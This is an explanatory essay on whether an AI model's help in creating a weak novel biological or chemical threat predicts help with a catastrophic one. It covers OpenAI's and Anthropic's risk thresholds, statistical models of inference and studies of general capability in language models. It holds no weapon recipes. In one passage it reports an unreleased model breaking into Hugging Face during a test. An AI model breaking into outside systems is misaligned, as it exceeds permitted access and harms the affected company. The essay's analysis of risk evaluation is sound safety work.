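# Does the ability to create one novel biological or chemical threat predict the ability to create another, more dangerous one?

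## The claim and where it comes from

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, is a set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from the company's AI models. In the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the people who might use a model to make them, OpenAI wrote that creating "a weak novel threat is also a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". By OpenAI's reasoning, if someone has used a model to make even a weak new weapon of this kind, a new weapon that kills on a large scale has become more likely.

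Developers have to judge the danger of a model from smaller, earlier signs because they cannot wait for a catastrophic weapon to find out whether the model helps to make one. Whether the ability to create a weak novel threat is a reliable sign of that danger depends on transfer, the degree to which success with one threat raises the probability of success with a different one.

### The levels of 2023

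OpenAI graded each kind of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For CBRN the grade depended on who could make what with the model's help. A known threat is an agent or weapon that already exists and that somebody reproduces. A "novel threat vector", in OpenAI's phrase, is a new means of causing harm. Novelty and severity are separate properties, since a new agent may well be less dangerous than the old ones. Above Low, which meant no more help than a textbook or search engine gives, the levels were these:

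- Medium: the model gives existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat.
- High: the model enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector, or it helps people with basic training in a relevant field (an introductory undergraduate biology course, for example) to create a CBRN threat.
- Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, or it helps anyone at all to create a known threat, or it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once somebody connects it to tools and equipment.

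OpenAI counted a new agent as "highly dangerous" if it was comparable to those in "CDC Class A". This refers to Category A, the most serious group on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list of biological agents. OpenAI thought such an agent could cause millions of deaths.

The definition of High covers any novel threat that an expert develops, and does not include the word "weak". OpenAI used that word in the column beside the definition, when explaining why even a weak novel threat should count. In the same sentence, OpenAI gave another reason, which is that defences such as vaccines are much weaker against new threats or do not exist. This second reason concerns how much harm a new threat would do, and it could be true even if success with one threat had no bearing on success with another.

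Once safeguards were in place, OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. The ability to create even a weak novel threat, which scored High, was therefore enough to hold back a release until safeguards lowered the score. OpenAI cited no study for this claim. It called its estimates of the levels from Medium to Critical "speculative" and said the empirical study of catastrophic risk from frontier models (the most capable models of their day) was at an early stage.

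### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels of ability, High and Critical. OpenAI now calls them capability thresholds and will require stronger safeguards at each. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, so the thresholds in this area concern biology and chemistry.

High now applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a person can do with an AI system beyond what the same person can do without it. Critical still includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

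| What the model makes possible | Level in December 2023 | Level in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known threat | Medium | None |
| An expert develops a weak novel threat | High | None |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| A person with basic training creates a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone, trained or not, creates a known threat | Critical | High (no separate level) |
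| The model completes the whole cycle without human intervention | Critical | Critical, for biological threats |

A model that helps an expert create a weak novel threat now meets neither threshold. High requires helping novices create known threats, and Critical requires the novel threat to be highly dangerous. OpenAI's general definitions lead to the same result. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open a qualitatively new route to it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a weak novel threat falls short of that scale.

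The Critical threshold's clause on models that work without human intervention covers any "regulated or novel biological threat" and sets no minimum for how dangerous a novel threat must be. Taken literally, the clause makes a model Critical if it produces a weak novel agent entirely by itself, while a model that helps an expert make the same agent meets no threshold. OpenAI may not have intended this difference.

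Version 2 lists twelve key changes, but OpenAI doesn't explain in any of them why it dropped the weak novel threat. In the closest entry, it redefines High and Critical as existing and new routes to harm, and says it removed Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its work. The other entries cover topics such as which categories to track, how to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, how to judge safeguards and who makes the decisions. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), draws the same contrast between existing and unprecedented pathways to severe harm and does not mention the dropped clause.

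Two explanations seem plausible, though both are guesses. The omission may follow from the new definitions, because High now means an increase in an existing danger, which excludes novel threats of any strength. Or OpenAI may have wanted to limit its thresholds to abilities that are dangerous in themselves, since one of its new criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm be severe. OpenAI could have made the change for either reason without concluding that the 2023 sentence was false. It still uses the idea elsewhere in version 2, where a superhuman research agent is the "leading indicator" for the Critical threshold in the AI self-improvement category.

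OpenAI's staff could also keep drawing the inference informally. The company commits in version 2 to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Someone might well take a weak novel threat as a sign that the model is near the Critical threshold, though the biological and chemical thresholds don't require anyone to do so.

### Later documents from OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and stated that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts CBRN abilities into three tiers. Tier 1 includes models that give experts minor uplift, while Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the biological and chemical wording of High and Critical. OpenAI lists the "discovery of novel agents" as an example for Tier 3, without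 saying how dangerous the agents must be. The tier's description, like that of Critical, requires high danger where the model helps an expert, but not where the model completes the whole cycle without human intervention. It is therefore again unclear where a model belongs if it helps an expert create a novel but weak threat.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The reasons concerned computer security, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). An upcoming model called Astra appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and during a test an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

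No third version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, so the wording of April 2025 is still the latest on novel biological and chemical threats. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it linked to its April 2025 post on version 2. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, including structured arguments about risk before it continues a large training run. It was still rating models as High and Critical on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On 18 November, OpenAI set out safety reviews for each stage from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

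### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes mainly between novel and non-novel weapons, and calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The definitions below come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026.

A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy them. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering is Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's current High threshold.

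A model meets CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. "Catastrophic" here means consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic explains the test using a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The model would let this team carry the work from design through to deployment without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The team would need such a specialist if it worked without the model or with only the best AI models of 2023.

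Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of February 2026, required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The revision lowered the required severity and changed the kind of team that Anthropic assumes. A weak novel threat falls below the threshold in both versions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, then, has a threshold today that an expert's weak novel threat would meet on its own, and neither has a direct successor to OpenAI's early-warning rule of 2023.

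### An indicator and a predictor

How much OpenAI claimed in 2023 depends on how strongly one takes the word "indicator". A leading indicator is a sign that raises the probability of a later event, by however little. A reliable predictor is a sign after which the later event is probable, and which holds up across cases. Let *W* stand for the fact that someone has created a weak novel threat with a model's help, and *C* for the ability to create a catastrophic one with it. For *W* to be a leading indicator of *C*, only this has to hold:

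P(*C* | *W*) > P(*C*)

For *W* to predict *C*, *C* must be more probable given *W* than it was before anyone knew about *W*. *W* is a reliable predictor only if P(*C* | *W*) is itself high and stays high across different models, people and threats.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of *C* is 1 in 1,000 initially and 1 in 50 after *W* happens. *W* makes the catastrophic ability twenty times as probable, a large increase for an indicator. But anyone who concluded from *W* that the ability was present would still be wrong 49 times out of 50.

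How strong the evidence must be depends on what a developer plans to do with it. Delaying a release while engineers add safeguards does limited harm compared with millions of deaths, so a weak indicator may justify it. Claiming that a particular model can help create a highly dangerous novel threat requires much stronger evidence. OpenAI used its sentence for the more modest purpose of explaining why a weak novel threat belonged at the High level. It reserved the Critical level for highly dangerous novel threats.

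### Which inference, and whose ability

Two threats can differ in several respects, and people who ask whether one success predicts another often have different pairs in mind. At least three inferences are at stake:

- From one novel threat to another of the same kind. The field and the severity stay roughly the same, and the doubt is whether the success was repeatable or a piece of luck.
- From a weak novel threat to a severe one. This is the inference OpenAI drew in 2023. It is strong if the same obstacles stand in the way of both threats. If the severe threat poses problems that never came up in making the weak one, the earlier success has much less bearing on it.
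- From one field to another, such as from chemistry to biology. OpenAI relies on an inference of this type now. In a footnote to version 2 it undertakes to give priority to biological tests and to use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The reason it gives is that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it is no evidence that ability in biology and ability in chemistry go together.

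Evidence for one of these inferences may only weakly support the others. For example, a team that had made five new but weak chemical threats would have shown that it could repeat its success, but not that it could make a severe chemical threat or a biological one. To make a catastrophic biological threat, the team would have to move to a new field and a higher level of severity at once.

The ability may also belong to the model or to the expert. OpenAI's 2023 phrase, that the model "enables an expert", describes something they achieve together. If the model supplied the decisive knowledge, other people with access to the model may be able to use that knowledge, and the same expert may find it useful for a different threat. If the expert supplied it, the success is mainly evidence about that person, who might have managed without the model and whose skill may not extend beyond a speciality.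 The clause on work without human intervention attributes the ability to the model alone. Anthropic's CB-2 comes close to that, because it depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist, although a team of people still does the work. To measure the model's contribution, a tester has to compare what the same expert, or equally skilled ones, can do with and without it.

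## What a single success can show in theory

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, observed in *A System of Logic* that one case is sometimes enough to settle a general question, while thousands of cases sometimes settle very little. When a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people accept that every other sample will have them too, and their only doubt is whether the chemist made a mistake. Yet all the black crows ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in an unexplored region. Mill thought that anyone who could explain this difference would have solved the problem of induction, which is how people can justifiably reason from observed cases to unobserved ones.

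According to *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003), how far we can generalize from one sample depends on facts about the material, not on a universal rule of logic. Norton compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all of them do, and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all of them do. The first is safe because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. The second is unsafe because "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

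Mathematics can't establish whether the ability to create one novel threat is also the ability to create others, but it can show how much the answer matters.

### A second success of the same kind

The simplest inference is from success at creating one novel threat to success at creating another of the same kind and difficulty. Here, a "system" is whatever creates the threat, either an AI model alone or a model together with the person using it. This inference assumes that a system's attempts are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a series of results doesn't depend on their order, so a success followed by a failure is as probable as a failure followed by a success. The logician W. E. Johnson defined this idea in 1924 as the "Permutation-Postulate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti later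 proved that if attempts are exchangeable however long the series runs, an observer can treat the system as having a fixed but unknown success rate, with each attempt succeeding or failing independently at that rate.

Call the rate *p*. It differs from one system to the next. The chance that a randomly chosen system succeeds once is the average of *p* over all systems, written E[*p*], and the chance that it succeeds twice running is the average of *p*². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a second success after one success:

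P(second | first) = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*, which measures how widely the systems' rates are spread. If all systems have the same rate, the variance is zero, and a first success does not change the probability of a second.

Statisticians often describe such a spread with a Beta distribution, which has two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger the sum *a* + *b*, the more closely the systems cluster around that average. One success has the effect of adding 1 to *a*, so the formula becomes:

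P(second | first) = (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

Two populations of systems can have the same base rate (the chance of success before anyone has seen a result) and still differ greatly in what one success reveals:

| | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Beta(10, 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Spread of the systems | About two-thirds succeed less than 0.1% of the time, and about one in forty more than 10% of the time | About 96% succeed between 0.5% and 2% of the time |
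| Chance of a second success after one | 1.1/11 = 10% | 11/1,001 ≈ 1.1% |

In the population on the left, most systems have almost no chance of succeeding and a few are fairly good. A success probably came from one of the good ones, and the chance that the same system succeeds again is ten times the base rate. In the population on the right, all the systems are about equally poor, so a success is mostly luck. One success therefore predicts another only to the extent that systems differ in an ability that both tasks require. Even on the left, a second success remains improbable, so the first does not reliably predict it, though it is a strong leading indicator.

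The choice of *a* and *b* matters a great deal when there is only one observation. Someone who claimed to know nothing about the systems might treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which means setting *a* and *b* to 1. After one success, the formula would put the chance of another at two-thirds. That figure would come almost entirely from the starting assumption, which already put the chance of a first success at one half.

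People seem to make this kind of judgement without formulas. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that people within a tribe are alike in skin colour but differ in weight.

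Kemp and colleagues model this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which somebody draws marbles from bags. For the question here, each bag corresponds to a system and each marble to an attempt. One black marble from a new bag strongly suggests that the rest are black if earlier bags each held a single colour, but it suggests very little about the rest if 20 earlier bags each held a mix. With two colours, their model uses the same Beta distribution.

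In the marble example of Kemp and colleagues, the learner estimates the spread from earlier bags, which show how uniform bags tend to be. If the model fixes the spread in advance, the earlier bags don't improve its predictions about a new one. Similarly, working out what one success with a novel threat means would require results from many systems, each tried on several threats. No such collection exists, so anyone who attaches a number to the inference is partly guessing the spread.

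### From a weak threat to a severe one

OpenAI's 2023 statement concerned a harder step, from a weak novel threat to a catastrophic one. These two tasks are not exchangeable, because succeeding at the easy one and failing at the hard one is much more likely than the reverse. The calculation therefore needs a separate term for difficulty.

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up in educational testing, provides one. Its users estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

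P = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* − θ))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the system's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the task, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Researchers now apply the formula to AI. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses it to estimate how hard test questions are for language models, and *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) presents it as the basic way to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of what it grades.

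Suppose that 90% of systems have ability 0 and 10% have ability 5, and that the weak threat has difficulty 2 and the severe one difficulty 5. These figures are invented, but they make the steps easy to follow:

| Chance of success | Low ability (θ = 0) | High ability (θ = 5) | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat (*d* = 2) | 11.9% | 95.3% | 20.3% |
| Severe threat (*d* = 5) | 0.7% | 50% | 5.6% |

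The last column is a weighted average that gives the chance for a system nobody knows anything about yet. For the severe threat, it is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.6%.

Now suppose a system succeeds once in creating the weak threat. High-ability systems make up a tenth of the population, but they succeed so much more often that they account for nearly half of such successes (9.5 of the 20.3 percentage points). The probability that this system has high ability therefore rises from 10% to 47%, and the probability that it can create the severe threat rises to about 24% (0.53 × 0.7% + 0.47 × 50%).

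The success makes the severe threat about four times as probable, though failure is still more likely. The increase comes entirely from learning which group the system probably belongs to. If all systems had the same ability, the success would not change the chance. The resulting chance also depends on the size of the high-ability group. If only 1% of systems belonged to it, the same success would raise the chance from 1.2% to 4.4%.

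*The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) proposes a similar way of reasoning. It divides the context of a problem into possible "circumstances", as a complement or sometimes an alternative to de Finetti's theorem. In the example, the two circumstances are low ability and high ability, and the weak success makes high ability more probable.

Applying this to real threats raises two problems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability as performance in one benchmark's field under one way of testing, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. So a θ used for weak novel threats may not apply to severe ones. The same paper notes that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise estimates of difficulty than the large samples of people who take human tests. For a severe novel threat that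 nobody has made, there are no results from which to estimate *d*.

### When a weak sign justifies acting

Whether a 24% chance justifies precautions depends on what they cost and what they might prevent. Weather forecasters have a standard rule for such decisions. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the event happens and nobody has acted, and *p* now the probability of the event. If acting prevents the whole loss, a person should act whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

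If the loss is ten times the cost of acting, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 10%. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* uses this ratio to explain to users of weather forecasts when to take precautions. In the Rasch example, the expected loss before any success is 0.056 × 10, or 0.56 times the cost of acting, so acting is not worthwhile. After a success with the weak threat, the expected loss is about 2.4 times the cost, so acting is worthwhile.

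The rule concerns the probability of the harm, but 24% is only the chance that the system succeeds with the severe threat in one attempt. A developer would have to lower the figure to account for the chance that nobody tries, and raise it if the same person can keep trying.

Imagine 10,000 systems, each of which makes one attempt at the weak threat and one at the severe threat:

| | Severe threat succeeds | Severe threat fails |
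|---|---|---|
| Weak threat succeeds | 483 | 1,542 (false alarms) |
| Weak threat fails | 77 (misses) | 7,898 |

A developer who took precautions after every weak success would act 2,025 times, and 1,542 of those would be false alarms. The developer would also miss 77 of the 560 severe successes. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calculates the average expense of such a policy by adding the cost of every hit and false alarm to the loss from every miss, then dividing by the number of cases. If each loss is ten times the cost of a precaution, the total before dividing is 2,025 + 77 × 10 = 2,795 times the cost of one precaution. Never acting would come to about 5,600 and always acting to 10,000. Using the indicator therefore costs about half as much as never acting, the cheaper of those two alternatives, even though about 76% of its alarms are false.

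The ratio of ten was chosen for illustration, and the indicator's usefulness depends on it. If the loss is less than about 4 times the cost of precautions, even a 24% chance does not justify them. If the loss is between about 4 and 18 times the cost, precautions are justified only after a weak success. Above 18 times, the original 5.6% chance is already enough, and a developer should act without waiting for any sign. This matters for catastrophic weapons, where the loss may be thousands of times the cost of delaying a release, although the base rate may also be far below 5.6%. The indicator is useful only when the probability needed to justify precautions falls between the probability before the sign and the probability after it.

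Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop responding. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, illustrates this with Aesop's fable. It puts the cost of a response at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and the loss from a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). On these figures, the boy should have raised the alarm whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his alarms might then have been false. The villagers stopped responding at a false alarm rate of around 67%, which is lower than the 76% in the Rasch example.

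Roulston and Smith then ask what the best warning threshold would be if people responded less often the more false alarms they heard. If the share of warnings that people heed equals the threshold itself, and all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common, the best threshold is about 58% even when acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss. But Roulston and Smith consider the second assumption unsuitable for rare and extreme events. When they assume instead that high probabilities are rare and that people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%. The argument for ignoring weak signs of novel threats and waiting for strong ones is therefore weak in the case that most resembles a catastrophic weapon. Developers may also be able to avoid some of the problem by committing to a response before any false alarm has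 discouraged them.

### Three ways the inference can fail

These results all assume that the success was a fair sample of what the system can do. Suppose a developer makes 20 independent attempts at the weak threat with one system, then announces a success without mentioning the other attempts. A high-ability system would almost certainly succeed at least once. A low-ability system probably would too, because each attempt fails with probability 0.881 and the chance that all 20 fail is only 8%. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of high ability. It raises the chance of success with the severe threat from 5.6% to only 6.0%, whereas a success would have raised it to 24% if the developer had made just one attempt.

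A reader who had the full record could draw a much better conclusion. A high-ability system succeeds about 19 times in 20, so if the other 19 attempts failed, this system almost certainly has low ability. Its chance of creating the severe threat would then be 0.7%, well below the base rate.

Selection across systems works differently. If 20 developers each try once with a different system and only a successful one publishes, the chance for that particular system is still 24%. But it would be a mistake to treat the publication as evidence about AI systems in general, because even if all 20 systems had low ability, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded by luck.

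An easy first threat weakens the inference in a similar way. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would very probably fail it were it false, a definition that Norton takes up in his survey of inductive reasoning. A threat that almost any system could create is not a severe test of high ability. The figures below vary the difficulty of the first threat and leave everything else in the Rasch example unchanged:

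| Difficulty of the first threat | Systems that succeed with it | Chance of the severe threat after that success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 89% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 55% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 9% | 41% |

If the loss is ten times the cost, success at difficulty 0 or below would not justify acting. OpenAI's sentence doesn't specify difficulty, because "weak" describes how much harm a threat could do, and a weak threat may be hard or easy to create. An observer would learn more about the system from a fairly harmless new agent that took great skill to develop than from one that took almost none.

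The two threats may also need different skills, in which case a single θ is the wrong description and statisticians can give each system several abilities instead. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a non-compensatory model, a task has a separate chance of success for each ability, and the overall chance is the product of these, so one weak ability is enough to make failure likely.

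The difference can change the decision. Suppose that creating the severe threat also takes a second ability, independent of the first but with the same distribution. Before any success with the weak threat, the chance of creating the severe one is 5.6% × 5.6%, or about 0.3%. A success with the weak threat, which tests only the first ability, raises this to 24% × 5.6%, or about 1.3%. The weak success again makes the severe threat about four times as probable, so it remains a leading indicator, but 1.3% is far below the 10% at which acting was worthwhile. If the severe threat depended on the second ability alone, the weak success would not change its probability.

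Research on planning, a field unrelated to weapons, provides some evidence that language models have separate abilities of this kind. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models from three families 1,040 planning problems of eight types and compared several statistical models of the results. A non-compensatory model with two abilities gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity, while a compensatory model with two abilities hardly improved on a model with one. The first ability concerned single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what follows from it. The second concerned the whole problem, such as whether a goal can be reached at all. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

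The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and planning puzzles are very different from biology or chemistry. Huang and colleagues still show that tasks which look like easier and harder versions of one skill can depend on two different skills. The same may be true of creating a weak biological threat and creating a severe one. The risk of a wrong prediction seems even greater when success in chemistry is used to predict success in biology.

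### When nobody has seen a weak success

The fact that no one is known to have created even a weak novel threat with a system suggests that the system is safe only if there is reason to believe that such a threat would have become known. Mill set this condition on any conclusion drawn from never having met a counterexample. Europeans, for example, saw only white swans for centuries because they had not looked where black swans lived.

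This condition is hard to meet for novel threats. Nobody may have made a serious attempt, someone who succeeded might keep it secret, or testers may have failed to draw out everything the system could do. In the Rasch example, if no one has tried, the chance of the severe threat stays at 5.6%. If there is an even chance that someone made a proper attempt and would have reported a success, hearing of no success lowers it to 3.5%. It falls to about 1% only if a proper attempt is known to have failed.

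Even after a system fails with the weak threat, a 1% chance that it would succeed with the severe one may be too high to accept. Precautions are still worthwhile if the loss would be more than about 104 times the burden of taking them. Of the 10,000 systems, 77 failed with the weak threat and succeeded with the severe one. A developer who always waited for a success with the weak threat before taking precautions would be unprepared for about one in seven of the severe successes.

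Further failures lower the estimated chance of success, but slowly. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) population, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 0.1/(10 + *n*). Ten failures reduce it from 1% to 0.5%, and it takes 90 to reach 0.1%. These failures are also informative only about threats that need the same ability. If creating a severe threat takes a skill that creating weak ones doesn't, a system could fail to create every weak threat that testers choose and still have that skill.

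## Whether an AI system's skill at one task predicts its skill at another

No one has results from many AI systems on several novel threats, so the closest substitute is performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers have tested thousands of language models on tasks such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and science questions. If the models that do well on one kind of task also do well on the others, success in one field is some evidence of ability in another.

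Researchers measure this by correlating models' scores on different tests. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if fitting a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other, and negative if models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. To summarise many tests at once, researchers use factor analysis, or a related method called principal component analysis, to find a few weighted combinations of the scores that account for most of the variance between models. These combinations are called factors or components. If one factor accounts for nearly all the variance, the models rank in much the same order across the tests.

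The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human tests. In language models the share is often higher.

### How much one factor explains

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The paper concluded that three factors described the results best, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance, but the largest explained only 33%.

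Studies with more models found a stronger common factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models in a public repository, leaving 591, and found a general factor across 12 tests. According to Krakauer, this factor explained 66% of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models on eight tests.

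Ruan and colleagues also showed that results on easy tasks can predict results on hard ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they worked out how scores on simple tests relate to performance on agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps, and then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on those tasks. This resembles OpenAI's inference from a weak threat to a severe one. However, Ruan and colleagues could extrapolate from the weaker models' scores on the agent tasks, whereas no such scores exist for severe novel threats.

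The general factor also appears in newer and larger collections of results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

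Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It justifies the single score by the strong agreement between tests. Epoch AI reports that, across 15 of the tests, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for two tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. The correlation was therefore only a little weaker across categories, but these were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and did not separate biology from chemistry. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general factor was weaker and explained about half of the variance.

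| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of shared variance only) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
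| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of tests. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

When *r* is 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance for 5 tests but 52% for 27 tests. Even if five tests were uncorrelated, it would explain 20%. The share also depends on which tests are chosen. Krakauer's five tests cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, while Epoch AI's also include watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game.

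A high percentage of explained variance can also make one score seem to predict another better than it does. If the general factor explains 75% of the variance on a test, 25% is left unexplained. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so a prediction based on the factor will typically be wrong by about half the standard deviation of the scores.

### What the general factor may represent

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything, and larger models are usually better than smaller ones. Scores on different tasks will therefore be highly correlated across any wide mix of models, even if the tasks have little in common.

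Krakauer tested this by removing the trend over time from each model's scores. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between the five tests was still 0.71. Kearns made a similar adjustment for size, measured by the number of parameters. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Age and size explain part of the general factor, but much of it remains. Among models of the same age or size, those better at one task still tend to be better at others.

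Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size. The evidence for this is mixed. When Kearns used a statistical model that included size and allowed for an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, the dominant factor was replaced by two that accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But a version with the S-shaped relationship and without size gave almost the same split. The S-shaped relationship, rather than size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

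Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at many things together because developers work on each of them. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, would look much the same in either world.

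The "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's title is its name for a second, much smaller component, on which several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models high on it were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

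Whether a model that helped create one novel threat could help create another depends largely on which explanation is closer to the truth. In a deep world, the model would probably have an ability that was useful for other threats. In a contingent world, its abilities would depend on what its developers had trained it to do. Developers presumably don't train models to create weapons, so a success would mainly show that the model's training in legitimate science happened to cover what that threat required. A different threat might depend on science that the training covered less well.

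### Why a high correlation can mislead about the strongest models

The correlation between scores on two tests can be high across all models and still be low among the best ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. It happens because the best models' scores differ less from one another than the scores of models in general, while the typical error in predicting one score from the other stays the same.

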